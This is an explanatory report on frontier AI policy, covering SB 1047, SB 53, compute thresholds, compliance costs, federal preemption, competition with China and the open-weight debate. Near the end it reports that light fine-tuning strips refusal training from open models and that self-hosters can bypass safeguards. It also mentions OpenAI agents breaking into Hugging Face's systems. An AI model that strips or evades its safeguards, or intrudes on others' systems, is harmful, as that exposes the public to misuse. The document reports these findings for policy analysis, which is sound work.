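The tobacco comparison raises a fair concern about incentives, but it is a poor match for the evidence available in 2024. Cigarette makers denied a harm that was already killing their customers, whereas nobody in 2024 had identified a mass-casualty attack that AI had made possible. AI companies themselves published some of the most worrying findings over the next year. The undisclosed ties justify reading the seventeen researchers' argument more skeptically, but they do not refute it.

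Casper and colleagues distinguished substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by making them document tests or report incidents. They conceded that limited knowledge could be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argued that it was a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They listed fifteen process rules that would produce evidence, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had adopted nine of the fifteen fully and five partly, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute.

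They defended compute thresholds on similar grounds. If a threshold wrongly covers a company, the company does some unnecessary paperwork under a process rule but may have to withhold a harmless product under a substantive one.

Both groups therefore saw value in compulsory disclosure, and both thought weak evidence could justify delaying stricter rules. SB 1047 would have imposed both at once. It would have required developers to publish their protocols and report incidents (process rules) and banned them from releasing models with an unreasonable risk (a substantive rule).

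### Disclosure as a source of evidence

In September 2024 Newsom asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley to advise the state. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025. Rishi Bommasani, first author of the September call for better evidence, was one of its two lead writers.

The working group took no position on any bill, but it rejected the idea that governments must see harm before they act. It counted forecasts, simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past technologies as evidence. The group wrote that people do not need to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. It also warned that the opportunity to set up good rules might not last.

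The evidence had changed in the nine months since the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its early-warning level for help with major cyberattacks. These were developers' judgments about what their models could do, based largely on tests, and were far from proof that real attackers would succeed, but they were the sort of empirical trend Newsom had asked for.

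The main recommendations of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* would give governments more of this evidence. Developers would publish their safety practices and test results. Outside researchers would have legal protection when looking for flaws, and whistleblowers would be protected from retaliation. Companies would report harmful incidents, at first under a narrow definition so that important reports did not get lost among trivial ones. The report advises against using compute thresholds alone and says they work best as a first filter. It also recommends that legislators be able to replace compute as the measure, as well as adjust the threshold. Three months after the report, California enacted SB 53, a transparency law that put much of this compromise into practice.

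Disclosure is best at revealing harms that happen often. Regulators can learn from many reports of AI-assisted fraud, but the first report of a successful biological attack would come after people had been harmed. Most of the useful evidence about catastrophic misuse therefore has to come from tests before release, and without independent testers the public sees only the tests that developers choose to run. The California working group acknowledged that evaluation methods were still immature, and that companies and professionals in other fields often fail to report incidents even when the law requires it. It therefore wanted outsiders to verify what developers disclosed.

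### Amodei's 2026 reassessment

By June 2026, Amodei thought disclosure alone was no longer enough. Anthropic had supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and he still considered them the right choice for 2025. Now he wanted compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay. The main change was the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with such strong hacking abilities that he considered the danger to banks and critical infrastructure beyond doubt. He thought biological risks might soon follow.

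Amodei gave two reasons for having started with disclosure. The first was that nobody knew enough to write good strict rules. The second was that few policymakers would have accepted them, so measures such as transparency laws "felt like all that was possible." Newsom was right to veto SB 1047 if the first reason was decisive, but if the second was, the bill might have been good policy proposed at a politically unfavorable time. Amodei does not say in the essay how much weight each reason carried.

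His claim that early strict rules would probably have missed the real risks is also only partly convincing for SB 1047. Anthropic's 2026 proposal would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the others. SB 1047 covered the first three in some form, and its penalties would have been in force for five months when the essay came out. California's legislators could still have ended up with poor tests for the right dangers, as Anthropic says happened with its own framework. The claim is therefore much stronger against a law that prescribes particular tests than against a general duty of care.

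Opponents of SB 1047 can cite the essay, in which Amodei, who heads a safety-focused company and had wanted action by the end of 2025, says that strict rules would have been premature. Supporters can reply that although his 2023 warning of serious danger within two to three years was about biology, a serious danger from cyberattacks arrived on roughly that schedule. Amodei also worried that the policies now under discussion were at least a year behind the technology. If a bill introduced in June 2026 moved at SB 1047's pace, its first penalties would start in May 2028.

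The episode is weak evidence that transparency laws produce the knowledge needed for later rules. Amodei attributes the change to Mythos Preview's capabilities, which Anthropic would presumably have discovered without any law. He does not mention any legally required disclosure that alerted governments to the danger.

### Setting a trigger in advance

A government can avoid waiting indefinitely for evidence if it decides beforehand what evidence will make it act, as Bengio, Hinton and their coauthors suggested in 2023. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a "blueprint" that would match specific conditions, such as a dangerous capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a danger is could still agree on what to do if it appears. The researchers left writing the blueprint for later work. To make it binding, a legislature would have to specify in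 law what is measured, who measures it and what rule follows from the result.

When strict rules would take effect depends heavily on what evidence triggers them. A law passed in 2024 could have imposed them as soon as a leading developer could not rule out that its model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 would have triggered that law in May 2025, seven months before the deadline. If the law had instead required a laboratory trial in which novices did much better with AI than with the internet alone, the mid-2025 trial would not have triggered it. If it had required an actual attack, the rules would have taken effect too late to prevent the first one.

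A trigger based on developers' own tests would give them a reason to test less rigorously, and if the resulting rules applied only to the company that reported a danger, they would penalize it for being candid. The trigger would work better if independent testers ran the tests and the rules covered every developer with a comparably capable model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests asking of any threshold when its value becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Training compute is known early and is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to risk. Tests of dangerous capabilities are more relevant, but people can run them only once a model exists, and experts still disagree about which tests to trust.

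Because of that disagreement, a trigger also needs a date. The law could say that if nobody has agreed on a reliable test by then, the strict rules take effect anyway unless the legislature votes to postpone them. Companies would then have a reason to help develop good tests, since a lack of evidence would no longer hold off the rules. A sunset clause of the kind Frazier wants could end the rules if the danger turned out to be small. This arrangement would sometimes impose strict rules over a false alarm. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 was a precaution and could have been a response to a false alarm. A trigger that required firmer proof would avoid such false alarms, but it might leave very little time to respond to a real danger.

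## Industry's objections: coverage, cost, conflicting state laws and competition with China

Any binding rule has to define which companies it covers, and the usual definition is a compute threshold. AI companies and their investors argued that such a threshold would cover the wrong companies. They also said that compliance would cost too much, that every state would write its own version, and that China would gain from any delay.

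### Whether compute measures danger

The bluntest critic was Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wrote in March 2024 that "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips". *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument* (Hays, 2024) reported Amodei's reply that by this logic nobody should have feared Hitler either, because "The whole universe is math." Amodei had the stronger argument, since something can be described as mathematics and still be dangerous.

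In 2024 Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, objected that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that this makes thresholds written into law "shortsighted" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

A short calculation shows what she meant. For most language models, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

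where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model predicts a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it.

Some models use only part of their network at a time. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but sends each token through only 37 billion of them, so P is 37 billion. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives D as 14.8 trillion. The estimate is therefore

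6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold and about a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold in both SB 1047 and SB 53. If every token had passed through all 671 billion parameters, the total would have been about 6 × 10^25, well over the EU's threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the figures needed to repeat the calculation for two newer models.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Share of EU threshold | Share of California threshold |
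|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% | 9.7% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cross the EU's compute threshold with 3% more compute, and it may already have crossed it under the EU's method of counting. The 3% figure is based only on pre-training, the long first run on general text. A recital in the AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, also includes later steps such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. They found that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the pre-training total, though it can add as much as 14%. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding and then merged their skills into one model, so its later steps may have used an unusually large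 amount of compute.

A regulator with DeepSeek's records could settle the question, but outsiders often have to guess. The research group Epoch AI tested a way to estimate compute from a model's test scores, using several models whose real figures it knew. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the EU's threshold, but the real figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

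The largest Chinese models are probably over the EU's compute threshold now. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists 104 billion active parameters for the company's model. A model that size would cross the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, half as many as DeepSeek used for V4. But training keeps getting more efficient. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a base model that activates at most 16 billion parameters and performs about as well as V4-Pro's base model, which activates 49 billion. Each training token therefore takes no more than a third of the compute.

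Extra compute does not guarantee a better model either. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, roughly fifty times the figure for V4-Pro. Yet Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model. It suggests that a capability that normally takes 10^26 operations of training might take only 10^24 if the model uses enough compute on each answer. That hundredfold reduction is hypothetical, but a much smaller one would have been enough to bring a model under the EU's threshold.

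SB 53 adds a revenue test, so its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies meet it. The test protects start-ups, but a company's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its model is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had warned against judging developers by their size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. A size test can also cover a huge company outside the AI industry that is only experimenting with the technology.

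Heim and Koessler accept many of these limits but still defend compute as a first filter. The company that rents out the chips can check a developer's compute figures, and a developer who cuts compute to escape the rules will usually end up with a weaker model. Training costs also rise with compute, so a threshold automatically exempts most small developers. In their scheme, models above the threshold get closer scrutiny, and tests then determine which safeguards each model needs.

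A filter of this kind can miss a few models and still work if the regulator can add them later, as the AI Act allows. The European Commission can also consider test results and the number of users, and a scientific panel can alert it to risky models below the threshold.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10^25 by about the middle of 2025. It had already put xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26 when Brookings wrote that no model had yet reached California's threshold of 10^26. If current trends continue, Epoch AI expects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Many of those 200 will be far behind the best models of their day, but their developers will still face duties meant for frontier models.

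*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers a definition that would age better. It counts a system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the leading models by three to six months in reasoning, so that definition would include it. Performance tests come too late for duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft, but a law could base those duties on compute and the release rules on performance.

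The coverage objection is a good one against any law that imposes strict duties based on compute alone. But the obvious remedy is to cover more developers, including some who release open-weight models, and few of the companies raising the objection wanted that.

### What compliance costs

Part of the cost of complying with a safety rule is fixed. A developer needs lawyers, auditors and testers whether it has a hundred customers or a hundred million, so the same rule burdens a small company more. Brookings reports that some venture investors worried even about start-ups that SB 53 does not cover, because customers and later investors may come to expect the same paperwork from them.

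Frontier AI laws are too new for good studies of their effects, but privacy laws have a longer record. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones then fell by half. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% just after the law took effect, and that the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated.

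California's own privacy law was also expected to be expensive. In 2019, economists working for the state's Attorney General estimated that businesses would initially spend about $55 billion to comply, with a typical company of more than 500 employees spending about $2 million.

These findings are a serious warning about rules that apply to nearly everyone. The GDPR covers any business that handles Europeans' personal data, including a single programmer with a free app. SB 53's main duties, by contrast, cover a handful of companies. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimates that training each of the most advanced models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that this cost is rising 2.4-fold a year.

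Suppose that complying with a frontier law costs $10 million a year, five times the privacy estimate for a large company. That would be about 3% of the cost of a $300 million training run, and 2% of revenue for the smallest company above SB 53's revenue threshold. SB 1047 had no revenue test, so a start-up that had spent just over $100 million on its only model would have paid about 10% of that amount each year to comply, a real burden for a company with few customers.

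The total cost of compliance also matters for the inequality. On the lower estimate of danger, the benefit of early rules was about $80 million over two years. Eight companies paying $10 million a year would spend $160 million over the same period, so the rule would cost more than its benefit even if it slowed nobody down. If a simple duty to publish cost each company $2 million a year, the total would be $32 million, which is less than the benefit. On the higher estimate, the benefit is $25 billion, far more than either total.

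Regulation also costs governments money. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, will need billions of dollars over ten years to collect and review mandatory reports of cyber incidents. That system covers far more organizations than a frontier AI law would. The report describes the benefits as likely to be much larger than the cost.

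Delay could cost more than all of this. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in about $42 million a month, so a mandatory test that delayed a new model by a month could in principle cost it four times the assumed compliance bill. The real loss would be smaller, because the company would keep selling its older models. Still, the cost objection is much stronger against rules that can stop a release than against rules that only require disclosure. Brookings notes that much of SB 53 only requires what the major companies already said they did.

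### Conflicting state laws

A company sells the same frontier model everywhere, so fifty different laws could mean fifty definitions of a covered model and fifty sets of reports. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues for a single federal law that overrides state laws. He says that earlier digital technologies have shown a regulatory patchwork to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". According to Brookings, OpenAI and Google did not oppose SB 53 but stressed the need for federal preemption. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked the White House to shield companies from state AI rules if they worked voluntarily with the federal government.

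In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a broader measure, which would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years without creating a federal safety rule to replace them. Senators first tied the moratorium to federal broadband money and then discussed shortening it to five years. On July 1 they voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

California enacted SB 53 three months later. Supporters of preemption tried and failed to attach it to the annual defense bill that autumn. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and it threatened some of the broadband funding of states whose laws the administration considered onerous. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) explained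 that California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot by itself repeal a state's law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The privacy group EPIC has fought every federal attempt at preemption since that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were nonetheless increasingly regulating AI six months after the order.

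In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a compromise. According to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, their federal framework would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and bar states from enforcing their own laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that this preemption had made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding the states if the federal standard was too weak. Trump opposed new federal restrictions, calling the alarm about AI a "hoax".

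The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects this to make a federal standard more likely without ending the patchwork of state laws. By early December, Trahan was backing a revised bill that would leave stronger state laws in place. Congress had still passed neither a federal safety law nor a ban on state ones.

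The patchwork of state laws is easy to exaggerate where catastrophic misuse is concerned, because most state AI laws deal with other matters, such as fake images, chatbots for children and automated hiring. The few laws on frontier AI do differ in their penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation in California's SB 53 and were up to $30 million in the bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025. But SB 53 lets a company comply by meeting a comparable federal standard, so California had already planned for a national law. Brookings also expects companies to follow California's rules everywhere, as they did with the state's privacy law, because separate practices for each state are impractical.

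If companies adopt the strictest state's rules nationwide, Californian legislators are in effect regulating people in Texas and Ohio who never voted for them. This gives the industry a fair argument for Congress to act, but a poor one for a moratorium on state laws with no federal rules to replace them. In 2025, such a moratorium would have meant no binding American rule on frontier models by the deadline.

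The two sides disagree mostly about whether a federal law should be a floor, which states can exceed, or a ceiling, which they cannot. A ceiling gives companies certainty that a floor mostly doesn't, but it prevents states from responding if Congress sets a weak standard and doesn't update it for years. A ceiling that expires, as Obernolte and Trahan first proposed, would put some pressure on Congress to update the standard.

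### Competition with China

In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, made the usual China argument. He told reporters that AI companies could regulate themselves, but "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI", because the United States would lose its edge. For anyone worried about misuse, a more troubling version of the argument is that if American rules slow only American developers, attackers will eventually turn to Chinese open-weight models that no American law can withdraw, and defenders will have weaker tools.

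How much delay the United States can accept depends on the size of its lead. DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months is for reasoning, and the gap looks larger in hacking. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports tests of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI planned to release as an open-weight model in July 2026. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. That beat the previous open-weight record of 24% but was well behind the best closed models. In a long attack scenario, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished it once in ten attempts, and the strongest American models finished it six or seven times.

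The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary attacker would face those safeguards, so the practical advantage of using an American model is smaller than these scores imply. The comparison therefore supports the China argument in one way, because safeguards on American models protect the public less as open-weight models improve.

A three-month wait before each American release would erase the American lead over DeepSeek in publicly available models, if the low estimate of that lead is right. It would reduce the lead in research much less, because developers could keep training new models and using them internally while they waited. A halt to training would shrink the American lead far more. Johnson was attacking a moratorium. That criticism applies to the twenty-year plan in *A Narrow Path*, but not to SB 1047, which required no official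 approval before release, and even less to a duty to publish test results.

China also regulates its AI developers. Brookings describes a system of algorithm registration, content moderation and security assessments for models that could mobilize public opinion, and calls it more prescriptive and centralized than California's. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to comply with national regulations of this kind. Heim and Koessler cite an early draft of a broader Chinese AI law that would have used training compute as one way to identify "critical AI" needing stronger safety and security measures.

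DeepSeek and Moonshot came within months of the frontier under this system, which is some evidence that regulation does not stop a country from competing. The evidence is limited because China's rules mainly control the political content of what services tell the public, and checking a chatbot for forbidden opinions may be much quicker than testing whether it could help someone make a pathogen. The rules also do little to address American concerns about bioweapons, since a model can pass a censor's review and still contain extensive knowledge of virology.

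Supporters of binding rules replied that some rules would protect the lead. A rival who steals a model's weights immediately gets the product of a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies already have a commercial reason to prevent such theft, but Wang and colleagues had found little published evidence that they were doing so. A company bears only part of the loss if a foreign government steals its model, so it has less reason to spend on security than the country does.

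This reply is convincing for security rules but has little bearing on other regulation. Protecting weights cannot stop DeepSeek from developing its own more efficient training methods. A country can require strong security without delaying any releases, but the reply doesn't settle whether audits or safety tests would slow American companies.

### Regulatory capture and election money

In August 2025 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used in AI, accused Amodei of regulatory capture, the use of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. "Lobbying for regulatory capture against open source will only stifle innovation," a spokesperson said. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) also reports that Amodei called it an "outrageous lie" that he wanted to control the industry because he thought only he could build AI safely.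 Anthropic pointed out that the national transparency standard he supported would apply to Anthropic too.

That answer is incomplete, because a rule can apply to a company and still help it. Anthropic already did most of what SB 53 requires, so the law cost it little and may have cost more for rivals that were less careful. The GDPR studies show that regulation can strengthen large companies without anyone intending it. But the thresholds in SB 1047 and SB 53 exempt the small competitors that a rule shaped by large companies would normally burden. Such capture is a greater danger with licensing, because a large company can afford the staff to win approval and a new one may not.

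Nvidia also had an interest, because Anthropic was then lobbying for stronger export controls on AI technology, which would limit where Nvidia could sell its chips. Companies that lobby against rules are also trying to shape regulation for their own benefit, and they have spent heavily on it. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described super PACs (political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) whose backers included OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. The groups aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them. Meta set up its own super PACs in 2025.

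The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. The network wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its initial $100 million is a hundred times SB 53's maximum penalty, which suggests that the donors expected state laws to cost them far more than the fines alone, perhaps because of delays or stricter laws later.

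Some of the industry's money also went to supporters of regulation. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of it be spent on elections. Across both networks, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races.

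The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's frontier AI bill and ran for Congress in 2026. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that race the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive race, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, also failed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The money had helped defeat one author of a state AI law, but it had not led Congress to override the law.

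## The objections of open-source developers

Large companies such as Meta, nonprofits, university groups and start-ups have all released open-weight models. None of them can monitor or recall downloaded copies. Open-source developers therefore feared that a law written for models hosted on a company's own servers would make open release impossible in practice, even if its drafters never intended that.

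### The case for open weights

Two of the best-known critics of SB 1047 were LeCun and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain. Both wanted governments to regulate harmful applications, not the underlying technology. Ng compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can end up in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if motor makers were held liable for the bombs, they would stop making useful motors. The comparison is fair for most uses of AI, but the two sides disagreed about its assumption that a model contributes no more to an attack than a motor does to a bomb.

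Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the academic version of the case in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The 25 coauthors included people at Meta, Mozilla AI, Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing models, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open models for research. They pointed out that some research into how models work and how to make them safe requires the weights. Scientists also need a model to stay the same so that others can repeat their experiments, but companies regularly retire hosted models. But to find out whether a model solved a test or had already seen the answers in training, a researcher also needs the training data, which few developers release.

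The argument intensified again in July 2026, when Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), this prompted an industry campaign against restrictions, which included an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By early August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026), including Hugging Face, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Meta. They wrote that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an open model without training their own or paying a frontier developer's prices, and that customers can keep sensitive data on their own machines and do not depend on a single supplier.

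Open-weight models can be much cheaper to use than closed models of similar ability, for attackers as well as legitimate users. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the prices of two such models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, while the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

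The signatories also argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Hugging Face recently used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. The AI safety researcher Henry Papadatos called this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

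Amodei raised a similar objection about biology in Anthropic's reply to the letter on July 27. He wrote that a sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against that weapon would take years even in the best case. The claim that openness helps defenders is therefore more convincing for software, which people can often repair within days, than for pandemics.

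### Whether open weights spread power

The letter's signatories wanted the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Amodei responded in a post on X on August 15. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reported that he agreed AI tends to concentrate power, but attributed this to the way models improve as developers put more resources into them. He thought open weights were slightly better on this but merely shifted power to whoever had the most computing capacity and chips. He preferred to constrain the leading companies through institutions such as the courts, and he supported creating a body like FINRA, the industry-run organization that polices American stockbrokers.

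Kapoor and colleagues had conceded part of this two years earlier. They expected open models to increase competition among companies that build applications, but thought this unlikely among companies that sell chips and computing power. Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Microsoft, which all signed the letter, sell the chips or computing power that customers need to run a free model. Their commercial interest in free models is at least as clear as Anthropic's interest in limiting free competitors.

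Amodei's reply does not distinguish the power to charge for running a model from the power to control the model itself. A cloud company can charge for running an open model, but a dissatisfied customer can take the same weights to a rival. Customers of a closed model don't have that option if its owner raises the price, changes how the model behaves or withdraws it. Open weights therefore greatly reduce an owner's control over existing models.

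Open models do much less to spread control over the next generation of AI, because training a frontier model takes enormous resources and the few companies that have them can stop sharing their models. Meta built its reputation in AI on the open Llama models, but according to Epoch AI's data, its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, is available only through the company's own service. Alibaba has also kept some of its strongest Qwen models closed.

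### Rules written for hosted models

Some of SB 1047's duties are easy to apply to open-weight models. Any developer can write a safety protocol and test a model before publishing it, and the bill's shutdown requirement covered only the copies a developer controlled. Other duties fit these models badly. Developers cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, so they will often not know that there has been an incident to report. They also cannot add a filter to those copies when someone finds a new way to misuse the model.

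Open-source developers objected most fiercely to liability for modified copies. If someone spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, the bill treated the result as a derivative of the original. It required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or materially enable a critical harm. LeCun argued that making developers responsible for what others did with their technology would end open release.

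This fear was partly justified. The bill would not have made developers automatically liable for a stranger's fine-tuning, since the Attorney General would have had to show a lack of reasonable care. But if anyone can easily remove a model's safeguards, a court might well have decided that no reasonable developer would publish a model that is dangerous without them. The bill would in effect have banned the open release of such models, and it would have required tests, audits and paperwork for models that stayed harmless after modification.

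SB 1047 would not have applied to any open-weight model available when Newsom vetoed it. Meta's largest, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well below the bill's threshold of 10^26. Open-source developers were worried that its successors might exceed the threshold, and about the start-ups and researchers who relied on Meta to keep publishing them.

A better-fitting rule could place some duties on companies that host open models for others. Kapoor and colleagues noted that dedicated hosting services know which models they are running and could do some monitoring with the developers. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through such services. Monitoring would catch careless attackers, but a careful one could rent unmonitored machines or wait, since models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within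 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### What an open model adds to the existing risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add to what attackers can already do. Their test has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish how great the risk already is without open models.
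3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters or criminal penalties.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the risk despite those defenses.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt, including by using open models themselves.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

The paper reached opposite results in two examples. People could already make fake sexual images of others with Photoshop, but open image models made this much easier for people without skills, ran on an ordinary laptop, and had already been used to harm people. The marginal risk was considerable, and defenses looked difficult. For programs that search software for security flaws, the paper reported no known evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. It judged the marginal risk to be low because attackers and defenders both already had automated tools.

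They also applied the test to seven published studies of misuse and found six incomplete, including one on biological weapons. An open model could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so could the internet, and a lack of information might not be what stops attackers. The coauthors stressed that an incomplete study was not necessarily wrong, but it did not show on its own that open models had made the world more dangerous.

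The test is valuable because it requires people to state what they are comparing an open model with. It does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, as the coauthors acknowledged, and it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. Its results also go out of date. The low rating for finding software flaws applied to the models of early 2024. In April 2026, AISI saw two closed models make some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023.

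Every release also changes the comparison. Once a powerful open model is available, the next one of similar ability adds almost nothing to what attackers have. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warned in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that increases in risk can each look acceptable but add up to a large one. Z.ai wrote the framework jointly with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization. A regulator could guard against this gradual increase by also comparing each new model with what was available on a fixed date several years earlier.

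### How well safeguards survive release

Developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned the relevant knowledge. This training works poorly once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues reported that a small amount of further training can undo the refusal training, and that even harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakens it. Most people lack the skill to remove safeguards from a large model, but they don't need it if one expert group does so and publishes the result.

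Government testers at AISI wrote that safeguards barely hindered their tests of recent open-weight models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison. CAISI added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

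The most promising alternative is to keep dangerous material out of the model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this at EleutherAI and AISI in *Deep Ignorance*, training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Before training, a program flagged every document containing at least two words from a list of terms common in sensitive biology. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training text. In a looser version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. This filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

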